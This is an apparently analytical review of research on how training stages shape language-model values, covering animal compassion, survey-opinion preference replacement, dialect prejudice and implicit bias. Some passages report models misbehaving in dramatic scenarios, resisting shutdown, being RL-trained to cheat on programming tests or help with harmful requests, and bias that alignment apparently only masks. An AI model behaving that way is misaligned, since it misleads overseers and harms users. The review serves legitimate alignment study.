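Kutasov and colleagues concluded that post-training had mostly failed to address this behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it, and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Adding documents before post-training made the model behave better, even with the later stages unchanged. Models trained without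 those documents also improved during RL, which would be surprising if RL had caused the problem.

The tendency wasn't especially hard to reduce. Unrelated post-training hadn't changed it, but misbehaviour fell substantially when the researchers made the safety training somewhat more relevant by adding descriptions of tools, even though the model didn't need the tools for the tasks.

### Compassion for animals

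Concern for animals suits this kind of experiment because ordinary post-training hardly covers it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained two copies of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model. They trained one on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, which presented concern for animals as something that competent organisations and helpful AI systems naturally have. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals. They trained the other copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

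The test, called ANIMA, has 26 open questions. Another model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful options. The researchers tested both copies, trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, and tested them again.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
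| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row compares two common training methods that differ in both the form and the amount of material, so the large apparent advantage of documents over example answers could come from either or both. The copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million for the copy trained on example answers. The documents were longer, and in the question-and-answer format the model learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens.

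About a third of the narrowing in the last row came from the other copy, whose compassion score rose while it trained on instructions unrelated to animals, so the narrowing can't all be the loss of a value. The test must also measure something besides compassion, perhaps how fully a model answers. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8 per cent. If that figure is comparable, the two copies ended only about 7 points above a model given no animal material.

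Models trained on the animal documents also scored higher on a short test that included compassion towards people. This advantage lasted better and was still there after further instruction training. Ordinary instruction data contains plenty of consideration for people and very little for animals, so the further training may have reinforced compassion towards people but not towards animals.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with Tice and colleagues', and suggest that the order of training is responsible, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. That may explain the comparison in the table. But when they started from a base model, ordinary SFT still greatly reduced compassion, while a form of RL did not. The amount of material is a more likely explanation. Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of stories, about a hundred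 times as many as the animal documents contained.

### Helpfulness training and coding training

The kind of unrelated training may also determine how much of a value remains. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already trained on 3,000 animal documents. The further training was on either general helpfulness or programming, with 5,000 examples for SFT and 1,500 for RL. They used a newer version of ANIMA, with 30 questions in English.

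| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on programming | 65.2% |
| RL on helpfulness | 15.4% |
| RL on programming | 30.3% |

SFT on helpfulness reduced the score by about 25 points, while SFT on programming made no statistically significant difference. When a farmer asked about culling a herd of wild horses, the model trained on helpfulness gave the methods, permits and cost per animal. The model trained on programming also listed culling as an option, but discussed how humane it was and suggested fertility control and adoption.

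Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training overlaps more with compassion than programming training does. Helpfulness examples change how a model answers people's questions, which is also how it expresses compassion, whereas programming examples mostly change other behaviour. This explanation is plausible. The difference also appeared outside English, although all the later training was in English. On 84 questions in other languages, the model trained on programming scored 48.6 per cent and the model trained on helpfulness scored 22.9 per cent.

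But Dolly, the dataset used for SFT, is poor helpfulness data, with known problems such as truncated instructions and factual errors. ANIMA includes control questions, which check that a model does not extend moral concern to things that plainly can't feel. After training on Dolly, the model's score on these questions fell from 56 to 22 per cent, so it may have become worse at answering questions in general. Better helpfulness data might do less damage.

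The RL results show the same difference with another helpfulness dataset, but the two RL versions also used different reward models. Both versions ended well below the original 60.2 per cent, so the claim that programming preserves the value holds only for SFT. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, the results don't show whether programming is unusually harmless or helpfulness unusually harmful.

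A second test, of moral reasoning in general, is less reliable. In one run, the model trained on programming led by 25.5 points on the test's 67 English questions. In another run, which added Malay and Hindi questions, its lead on the same English questions was 2.8 points and was not significant. Seawell and colleagues say the overall lead disappeared mainly because of the Hindi answers, but that can't explain why the English lead shrank.

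A fall in score doesn't show that a value has gone, and some of the compassion may have survived even the helpfulness training. The most useful missing comparison is with a model that had the same later training without the animal documents. On the older version of ANIMA, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that a Llama base model without animal documents scored only 17 to 20 per cent after ordinary SFT, about half of the 35.7 per cent here. This is only a hint, because the versions of the test differ.

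### Fossilization or attrition

These results resemble fossilization only superficially, because a language learner's fossilized errors persist despite teaching. The post-training that Tice and colleagues used hardly taught their models about deception or resistance to shutdown, so the effects of the stories survived with little training against them. The scores levelled off when the researchers continued with code and multiple-choice questions, but that training was unrelated to these behaviours, so the plateau doesn't show that the effects would persist despite teaching.

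Claude 4's behaviour with tools comes closer, because an old habit persisted through extensive safety training. But that training did not cover the situation in which the habit appeared, and the habit weakened once training resembled that situation more closely. This fits the explanation that errors persist for lack of corrective feedback. Long's term "stabilization" describes the habit better, since the evidence does not suggest that the model had become unable to change.

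In the animal studies, what the model had learned did not stay fixed, which is the opposite of fossilization. A closer parallel is language attrition, the gradual loss of a language that a person no longer uses. Disuse might also explain why compassion for people lasted better, if ordinary instructions kept exercising it. It explains less well why programming and helpfulness training had different effects, because neither gave the model much practice in considering animals, yet only one lowered the score under SFT. Interference from similar material may matter as much as disuse.

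The speed of relearning could show whether any of the value remains, as with the safe answers that Huang and colleagues reintroduced. In the animal studies, researchers could give a few compassionate examples to the model trained on the animal documents and then on Dolly, and to a model trained on Dolly but not on the animal documents. If the first model improved faster, the helpfulness training had suppressed the value without removing it.

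## Which values prevail when later training or prompts contradict earlier training

In the animal studies, compassion faded even though the later training had nothing to do with animals. Direct contradiction is a harder test because the later examples train the model to give the opposite answer to the same question, and it can't give both. Opinion surveys suit this kind of experiment because researchers can control exactly how many training examples support each side.

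### Opinions in controlled proportions

For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues collected American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave opposing answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. The party comparison had 200 questions. The researchers reworded 100 of these 25 times each to make 2,500 training examples, and kept the other 100 to test whether a learned preference carried over to new questions.

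They then made eleven versions of the training data. In one, every example gave the Republican majority's answer. The share of Democratic answers rose by 10 percentage points with each version, up to 100 per cent. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL, and SFT followed by both DPO and RL in either order. Their main measure was:

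agreement = answers matching the first group / answers matching either group

A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither group. A model amplifies an imbalance if its answers are more one-sided than its data:

amplification = agreement − first group's share of the data

This formula applies when the first group has more than half of the data. When it has less than half, the subtraction is reversed. Suppose 70 per cent of the examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 90 test questions and the Republican answer to 10. Its agreement is 0.9 and its amplification is 0.2.

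On questions the training data covered, Llama's average amplification for party opinions was 0.14 after SFT alone, 0.18 after SFT and DPO, and almost zero after SFT, DPO and then RL. On new questions, the models leaned the same way as their data but usually less strongly.

Some of this amplification comes from the way the researchers recorded answers. A model that learned a 70:30 mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 70 per cent on every question, but if only its most likely answer counts, it scores 1.0. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but remained. It largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Adding five times as many general-knowledge questions to the training data made little difference.

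The order of the options is a more serious problem. The models answered with an option's number, and when the researchers reversed the options, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so more Democratic training examples led to fewer Democratic answers. The models had evidently learned in part to choose a number rather than an opinion. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to option order, but the reversal still makes these experiments better evidence about how one trained habit replaces another than about stable values.

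### Replacing one preference with another

To test whether earlier or later training prevails, the researchers used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama, with scores for agreement with Democrats ranging from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version again on each of the eleven mixtures. The table shows the results for the two most extreme versions. An agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as balanced.

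| Later training | Model first trained only on Republican answers | Model first trained only on Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Balanced after 50% Democratic answers | Balanced after 50% Republican answers |
| DPO | Balanced after 70% Democratic answers | Changed sides between 60% and 70% Republican answers |
| RL | Still Republican after 100% Democratic answers | Balanced after 80% to 100% Republican answers, but never Republican |

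A second round of SFT removed the earlier preference in all eleven versions of the model, which became balanced when the new data was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. The other two base models gave the same result. DPO on balanced data left the models close to their old preference, and reversing a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing examples. RL did not make the fully Republican model balanced, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers.

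Sequences with both DPO and RL preserved the old preference most. When RL came last, between 4 and 8 of the eleven versions of each base model could not reach balance with any mixture. When DPO came last, the number ranged from none for OLMo to 7 for Qwen. But these models were also trained on the old mixture in the stage before the last, so they had learned the old preference twice before being trained against it. Their greater resistance may be due to this extra training as well as to the combination of methods.

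The learning rate was also 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and RL, so SFT may have replaced the old preference more thoroughly partly because each step could change the model more.

### Why the training objectives produce this

The objectives would lead us to expect a difference even at equal learning rates. SFT tries to reduce:

loss = −log(probability the model gives the example answer)

If half the later training examples give one answer and half give another, the loss is lowest when the model gives both answers the same probability, whatever it preferred before. The examples that contradict the old preference have the largest effect at first. The loss is 4.6 for an answer the model gives a probability of 1 per cent, and 0.01 for an answer it gives a probability of 99 per cent.

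DPO measures every change against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. Take the odds of the new answer, meaning its probability divided by that of the old answer. If DPO reached its lowest possible loss on a mixture of pairs, the result would be:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of pairs preferring the new answer / share preferring the old)^(1/β)

Here β controls how closely DPO ties the model to the frozen copy. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. With balanced data, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the model starts out 1,000 times as likely to give the old answer as the new one. If 60 per cent of the pairs prefer the new answer, its odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model still favours the old one. If two thirds prefer it, the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is just enough for the model to favour the new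 answer. The models in the table switched at roughly this proportion, although real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The formula also explains why DPO amplifies imbalances. If a model begins with even odds, a 60:40 mixture makes one answer about 58 times as likely as the other.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the DPO loss can fall substantially without changing which answer the model ranks first. In the 1,000 to 1 example, the loss on a pair in which the new answer is preferred starts at 0.69 and must fall to about 0.41 before the ranking changes. The stronger the old preference, the lower the loss has to go. This may be why DPO moved Bhatia and colleagues' models only part of the way towards opposing immigration.

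RL has a different difficulty, because it can only reinforce answers that the model actually tries. In this study the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the program chose one group's answer as the target, with a probability set by the mixture. Answers that matched the target earned between 0.7 and 1, and the others earned nothing. Each answer's effect on training depended on its advantage:

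advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If all eight answers are the same, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that gives the new answer 1 per cent of the time will include it in only about 8 per cent of its sets of eight (1 − 0.99⁸), and a model that gives it 0.1 per cent of the time will include it in about 0.8 per cent. A model trained only on Republican answers therefore hardly ever produces a Democratic answer that can be rewarded.

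DPO avoids this problem because each pair contains both answers. But it makes models very confident, which leaves little variety in their answers for a later round of RL to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason RL changed so little after DPO. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't be the explanation, because their version of RL had none.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL also preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT does. A new task can be solved in many ways, and RL tends to find one close to the starting model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. But they compared models that had learned the new task about equally well, whereas in the survey experiments RL often failed to teach the new preference, which made its preservation of the old one less useful.

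### Prompts and weight changes that push the other way

Two models can give the same answers after different histories, and one may be easier to change than the other. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 versions of Llama. They pushed each one towards the answers of the group it agreed with less, and measured:

flip rate = answers that switched to the other group's / answers that had matched the favoured group's

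Some prompts said that most people or most researchers gave the opposite answer, and others ordered the model to ignore the question and give the opposite answer. The researchers also steered the model's internal activity towards that answer. They changed the weights too, either by undoing half of the last training stage or by fine-tuning on 40 contrary examples about other questions. The table shows the flip rates for three two-stage training histories.

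| Push | Republican, then Republican | Neutral, then neutral | Republican, then Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt endorses the opposite answer | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Prompt orders the opposite answer | 2% | 58% | 2% |
| Steering of internal activity | 6% | 30% | 5% |
| Half of the last stage undone | 0% | 7% | 59% |
| 40 contrary examples | 20% | 27% | 37% |

Models trained twice on the Republican side almost never changed their answers in response to a prompt, and neither did models trained first on the Republican side and then on the Democratic side. The models that did change their answers had neutral training first. Among models that ended up Democratic, an order to give the opposite answer flipped 39 per cent of answers if the first stage had been neutral and only 2 per cent if it had been Republican. Resistance to prompts therefore seems to come from early one-sided training, even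 when later training favours the other side. Perhaps balanced training teaches a model that the question alone doesn't determine the answer, so the rest of the prompt has more influence.

Changing the weights flipped more answers in models whose earlier training had reversed direction. The 59 per cent for undoing half of the last stage is unsurprising, because that stage had made those models Democratic. The 40 contrary examples are a better test. After three stages of training, they flipped 83 per cent of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, 41 per cent in those that had gone from neutral to Democratic, and 28 per cent in those that had been Democratic from the start. The differences were much smaller after two stages, but the other two base models showed the same overall pattern. Even the most consistent histories gave limited protection, since the 40 examples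 still flipped at least a fifth of the answers on average.

These models may have resisted prompts partly because they were trained almost entirely on survey answers and had never learned to follow instructions in general. Ordinary assistants can be more accommodating. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how six models' answers to political questions changed depending on who seemed to be asking. All six moved much further right for a conservative Republican than left for someone with opposing politics. Models that initially leaned further left tended to move further right (a correlation of 0.80).

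If left-leaning answers expressed a firm value, the models that leaned furthest left should have moved least. But there were only six models, and those furthest left also had the most room to move right. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that some trained decisions do resist a contrary instruction from the operator, the business that deploys the model, and that further fine-tuning sometimes strengthened this resistance. How easily a prompt overrides training therefore depends heavily on the decision.

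### Preferences that reach other models

A preference can also reach a model that has never trained on an opinion. Developers often fine-tune a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers that favoured opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained three small models on the answers and measured the gap between students of opposing teachers:

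preference gap = agreement of one teacher's student − agreement of the other teacher's student

On average, the students differed in the same direction as their teachers, even after training on mathematics, but the effect was small. On the survey questions that the teachers' training had covered, the students' average gap was between 1.5 and 5.6 percentage points, compared with 63 points for the teachers. A gap of this size would rarely matter in a single conversation. But a developer who trains a model against a preference could restore a little of it by training the model on another model's answers to unrelated questions.

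### Contests with values from documents

In the survey experiments, both the earlier and later values came from post-training, so the results don't show whether SFT would replace a value from pretraining as easily. A version of the experiment that began with instruction-tuned models, which already had political leanings, offers a hint. After SFT on the survey answers, their agreement scores were almost the same as those of the base models, with an average difference of 0.02. The starting model made more difference after DPO or RL.

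*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closer to testing the two kinds of training against each other, because it used plain documents for one of them. The model was again the AI clerk, trained on 190 million tokens of documents about either the charter or the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples, of which 164 (2 per cent) contradicted the documents and the rest fitted both rules.

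| Documents | Followed the documents without contrary examples | Followed them with 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The contrary examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, so the amount of earlier text offered little protection against them. Across three models, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected the choices more than large changes in the number of documents did. This result makes sense if fine-tuning works like updating on evidence, because only 164 examples favored one rule over the other. The remaining 8,028 were ambiguous.

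Profit held up better than the charter, perhaps because the models had already been exposed to the idea of saving money in pretraining, whereas the charter was invented. The contrary examples weakened the charter without erasing it. The model trained on them followed the charter less as the required crew became more expensive, while a model without contrary examples followed it at every price tested. The fine-tuning seems to have changed how much expense the model would accept to follow the rule.

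Even training on equal numbers of examples for each rule weakened what the model had learned from the documents. Of these examples, 80 per cent fitted both rules, 10 per cent fitted only the charter and 10 per cent fitted only the cheapest-crew rule. The researchers mostly used one training run per condition, but a fall as large as 90 to 13 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Values taught through documents might hold up better if later stages reinforced them before any contradictory training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution using documents, then example answers, then RL. The constitution included rules to avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on a test, as well as a preference for America. The researchers then used more RL to reward the model for breaking one of the rules, either by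 helping with harmful requests in an unusual format or by cheating on programming tasks.

The models learned to break both rules. Halfway through the training on harmful requests, they gave harmful answers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model without the constitution. By the end, the rates were about the same. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution produced a similar delay, so the delay did not depend on the model learning that value. The preference for America often weakened too, even though the new training was not about America. But some effects of the earlier training persisted in different situations. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the models still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks.

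*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also found that earlier values can persist through contrary training. The researchers used RL to teach a model beneficial traits, then fine-tuned both that model and a copy without the RL to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the copy's score worsened by 0.36 and the RL-trained model's by only 0.08. On compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, the copy's score fell by 0.27 and the RL-trained model's by 0.16. The earlier training therefore limited how far the bad advice affected the model's behaviour outside medicine. Contrary training seems to prevail most reliably in situations that resemble its own examples, while earlier values are more likely to prevail elsewhere.

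Christian and colleagues' work on reward models still comes closest to testing later training against pretraining itself. As training went on, their Llama-based model ranked words such as "families" and "marriages" higher, and their Gemma-based model did the same for words such as "choice". Each moved towards the other's original preference. But the researchers used ordinary preference data, which didn't systematically oppose either model. A better test would be to train Llama to prefer "love" to "freedom" and Gemma to prefer the reverse, and count how many examples each needs. Also training each base model towards the preference it already has would show how many examples pretraining saves.

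### Interference without two languages

The results for DPO and RL resemble interference in language learners, since the old preference still affects answers after the model is taught a new one. But interference between languages depends largely on how the two languages differ. Here the pair of old and new opinions was the same in every case, and the amount of interference depended on the teaching method. After a second round of SFT, the models' answers showed hardly any interference.

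A second language also doesn't contradict the first. A Japanese speaker can learn to use articles in English and still leave them out in Japanese, because the situation shows which language to speak. Liu and colleagues' models had no such cue, so the new training was more like a spelling reform, which replaces the old forms of the same words. Khursheed and colleagues' models did have a cue, the unusual format of the requests, and their RL penalised harmful answers to plainly worded requests. The original gpt-oss-20b, given the same RL, still refused nearly all plain requests, a little like a bilingual speaker keeping two languages apart.

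The 40 contrary examples have a closer parallel in people who relearn a lost language. Some adults who were adopted from Korea as children relearn the sounds of Korean faster than people who never heard the language learn them. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in speech-recognition models trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. The models lost the first language almost completely and became as good at the second as models trained only on that. Yet they relearned the first language 14 per cent faster than models new to it learned it. Similarly, the models that had gone from Republican to Democratic answers often returned to Republican ones more readily than models with a neutral start adopted them.

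The parallel may be limited. The speech models kept traces of the lost language mainly in their earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, and almost none in the higher layers. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never trained on the first language, the advantage in relearning disappeared. A political preference presumably depends on more abstract features than the sound of a vowel. Swapping layers between survey models with different training histories would show whether traces of an old preference are also in the earliest layers.

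## When a model's stated principles and its behaviour disagree

A model may state one principle when asked directly and follow another in a task that never mentions it. One possible explanation is that instruction determines what a model says about its values, while exposure determines what it does. Second language researchers have a similar idea about students who can recite a rule but break it in conversation. They have found the idea hard to test because they disagree about which tests measure explicit knowledge and which measure implicit knowledge.

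### How language researchers separate two kinds of knowledge

In 2005 Rod Ellis gave second language learners the same five kinds of test that Kim and Godfroid later used. In the repetition test, learners said whether they agreed with a sentence before they repeated it. This works because a learner who is thinking about whether "the old man enjoy watching movies" is true may correct the verb without noticing.

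Ellis then found that people's scores on the timed judgments, the retold story and the repetition were correlated, and took these tests to measure implicit knowledge. Scores on the untimed judgments and the test of stated rules formed a separate group, which Ellis took to measure explicit knowledge.

Suzuki and DeKeyser objected in 2015 that a timed test may measure only explicit knowledge that has become fast with practice. They asked 63 Chinese speakers with advanced Japanese to press a button when they heard a particular word in a sentence, and then to repeat the sentence. People tend to press slightly later if the word follows a grammatical error, even when they are only listening for the word. Suzuki and DeKeyser used this delay to measure implicit knowledge. Accurate repetition correlated with scores on a test of stated rules but not with aptitude for implicit learning, which suggests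 that repetition depends at least partly on explicit knowledge.

Kim and Godfroid defend the timed tests with their own earlier study, in which 131 people took nine language tests. Those who were better at picking up a hidden pattern in a sequence of key presses also did better on the timed tests, but not on the reaction-time tests. This is roughly the opposite of what Suzuki and DeKeyser would expect.

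Maie and DeKeyser (2020) found that measures of implicit knowledge can disagree even about the same learners. They exposed 28 English speakers to a partly artificial language with fixed patterns and 21 others to a version with scrambled patterns. The first group was much better at judging new sentences. On some patterns, its members were right more often than chance even when they said they were relying on intuition, which suggests implicit knowledge. But on a button-pressing test, errors in the sentences slowed both groups equally, which suggests that the first group had no implicit knowledge.

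An indirect test does not reliably show what a learner has absorbed, and there is no reason to expect it to work better on a model. It shows how the model behaves in one more situation. Researchers need to run several such tests and check whether the results agree.

### Prejudice that appears only through dialect

The best-known evidence of a gap between models' stated principles and their behaviour concerns race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which people hear the same speaker in two dialects and judge the speaker's character. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version in a prompt about the kind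 of person who would say it, and compared the probabilities that twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, gave to different adjectives.

When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, GPT-4's five strongest associations were all favourable and included "intelligent" and "brilliant". When only the dialect indicated race, the five strongest were all unfavourable and included "suspicious" and "aggressive". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for statements in African American English and 22.8 per cent for those in standard English.

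Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what post-training contributes. The table shows how favourable the associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| How the prompt indicated race | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| By name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| By dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

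The associations with the name improved greatly, while those with the dialect hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback taught the model to conceal its prejudice. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which looks at dialects beyond American English, likewise argues that alignment makes bias harder to see without removing it. But Hofmann and colleagues compare only one pair of models, which may differ in more than the feedback. "Conceal" also suggests that the model has a real attitude and a false one, but the results show only that feedback changed some answers and not others.

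Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same tweets to test newer models in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, which had all been through post-training that discourages racist text. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Despite this training, the models rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the difference grew when they saw both versions together.

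Naming the dialect in the prompt generally made the difference larger. This doesn't fit the idea that post-trained models behave well whenever race is mentioned explicitly. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about a group of people, which developers are likely to train a model to answer carefully, while Kondapally and colleagues asked for ratings of a tweet. Their ratings of some traits, such as sophistication, may also partly measure how formal the writing is.

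### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

A second line of research adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories while researchers time them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on direct tests of bias. For example, when a question about two people from different groups didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 pointed this out 98 per cent of the time.

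Researchers gave eight post-trained models lists of words and asked them to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", beside each word. The models showed biases on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one typical answer, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. The models also made biased choices when assigning people to jobs or tasks. They refused to make about 20 per cent of these decisions but never refused a word list, so the lists evidently didn't trigger the refusals they had learned in post-training.

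*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a base model with its aligned version on a similar task using the words "black" and "white", which can refer to either race or colour. An unbiased model would link "black" to the negative words half the time. The base model did so 64.1 per cent of the time and the aligned model 91.4 per cent. When the prompts used racial names, the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5 per cent. The aligned model seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours, so its training about race did not apply.

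Post-training raised the score on the indirect task by 27 points, from about 64 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that exposure governs behaviour while post-training changes only a model's stated principles. If that were true, the score should have barely changed.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested newer models on fifteen of the same stereotypes, with and without reasoning. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every answer followed the stereotype.

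| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for GPT they had to compare two different models. Reasoning helped most with the stereotype that links race to guilt. It made no significant difference for skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have other common meanings. This fits the finding about colours.

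The researchers then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" tends to appear near unpleasant words and "restore" near pleasant ones, although people and models both rate such words as roughly neutral. The models showed the expected associations, and reasoning did not significantly change them. So reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. It probably lets a model apply what it learned about stereotypes in post-training. Reasoning may also make a bias test easier for a model to recognise, and the model might still discriminate in a task that looks less like one.

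### A matched pair of tests

Direct and indirect tests of the same norm can give different results, as with the norm that a student's sex should not determine what they study. An earlier version of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4 usually said yes when asked directly whether female students should study science.

For the indirect test, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" beside fourteen school subjects, half of them sciences. It used each label seven times. Five of the subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities, and five of those it gave to "boy" were sciences. The formula for bias is:

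bias = share of "girl" subjects that are humanities + share of "boy" subjects that are sciences − 1

The result is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. If both labels had been split evenly between sciences and humanities, it would have been about zero.

These two tests differ in format as well as directness. The direct question lets the model recommend science to everyone, while the list forces a choice between girls and boys, so a slight preference can show up only in the list. Even the direct question revealed a small difference, because GPT-4 always agreed that female students should study the humanities. The apparent gap between principle and behaviour may therefore be partly due to the difference in format.

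A fairer comparison would test a model's stated principles and its behaviour in the same format. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to choose Ben for management, though it rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. But since GPT-4 wrote the profiles, it may have given Ben more relevant experience, which would make him a reasonable choice.

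A researcher could instead write two fixed profiles and swap the names between them in half of the trials. The direct test would ask the model to choose between two policies for picking leaders, one that considers sex and one that doesn't. Suppose the model rejects the first policy in all 200 trials but chooses Ben to lead the management workshop in 130 of 200. Neither the profiles nor the forced choice can explain why it chose Ben 65 per cent of the time instead of about half.

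Indirect tests should also predict each other. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the word-list score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. This is encouraging, but the model did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word-list answers may have influenced its decisions.

### From reasoning to reply

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for the point at which models stop following their stated values. They use "pseudo-deliberation" to mean reasoning that appeals to values the model's reply then fails to follow. They collected 4,941 requests for advice, rewritten so that none named a value. In one, nearby farmers may lose their corn crop, and the user wonders whether to warn shops even if doing so makes prices crash.

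For each request, a model first stated whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values, such as security and power. It then answered the user twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Two GPT-4.1 models identified the values in the reasoning and the replies and labelled each one as encouraged, discouraged or neutral. On 240 examples, their agreement with human annotators was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two human annotators agreed with each other somewhat more, at 0.75 for which values were present and 0.81 for the labels.

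The researchers scored the match between stated values and replies from 0 to 1, giving rare labels as much weight as common ones. Random labels would score about 0.3. With reasoning, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.42 for GPT-4o, from 0.48 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.40 for Qwen3 8B, but rose from 0.48 to 0.50 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A second measure shows how small the effect of reasoning was:

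distance = total steps between stated and expressed labels / 20

The average distance between GPT-4o's stated values and its replies was 0.169 without reasoning and 0.179 with it. Moving from "encourage" to "neutral" on one value is one step, and each of the ten values can differ by at most two, so these distances equal about 3.4 and 3.6 steps out of a possible 20. Reasoning therefore widened the gap by only about 0.2 steps, which is small compared with the gap itself.

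The researchers also counted how often a value in GPT-4o's reasoning carried over to its reply. The table compares these rates with how often the model had said that its advice should encourage the value.

| Value | Survived from reasoning to reply | Model said to encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 68% | 81% |
| Self-direction | 55% | 85% |
| Universalism | 51% | 58% |
| Benevolence | 51% | 82% |
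| Tradition | 40% | 4% |
| Achievement | 38% | 26% |
| Conformity | 35% | 26% |
| Hedonism | 19% | 6% |
| Power | 17% | 0.4% |
| Stimulation | 17% | 18% |

Overall, slightly more than half of the values in the reasoning did not appear in the reply. Values rarely appeared in a reply unless they had appeared in the reasoning first. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour socially acceptable replies, which would suppress values like power and stimulation.

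There is a less worrying explanation for much of this. The four values that survived most often are also the four the model most often said to encourage. If a model considers whether a user would gain power over a colleague and then leaves power out of its advice, the measure counts this as suppression, even though the model has rejected the value as its stated principles would suggest. A short reply also has less room than four steps of reasoning. Benevolence is better evidence of a real gap, because the model usually said to encourage it but dropped it about half the time. A stricter count would include only values the model had said to encourage for that user.

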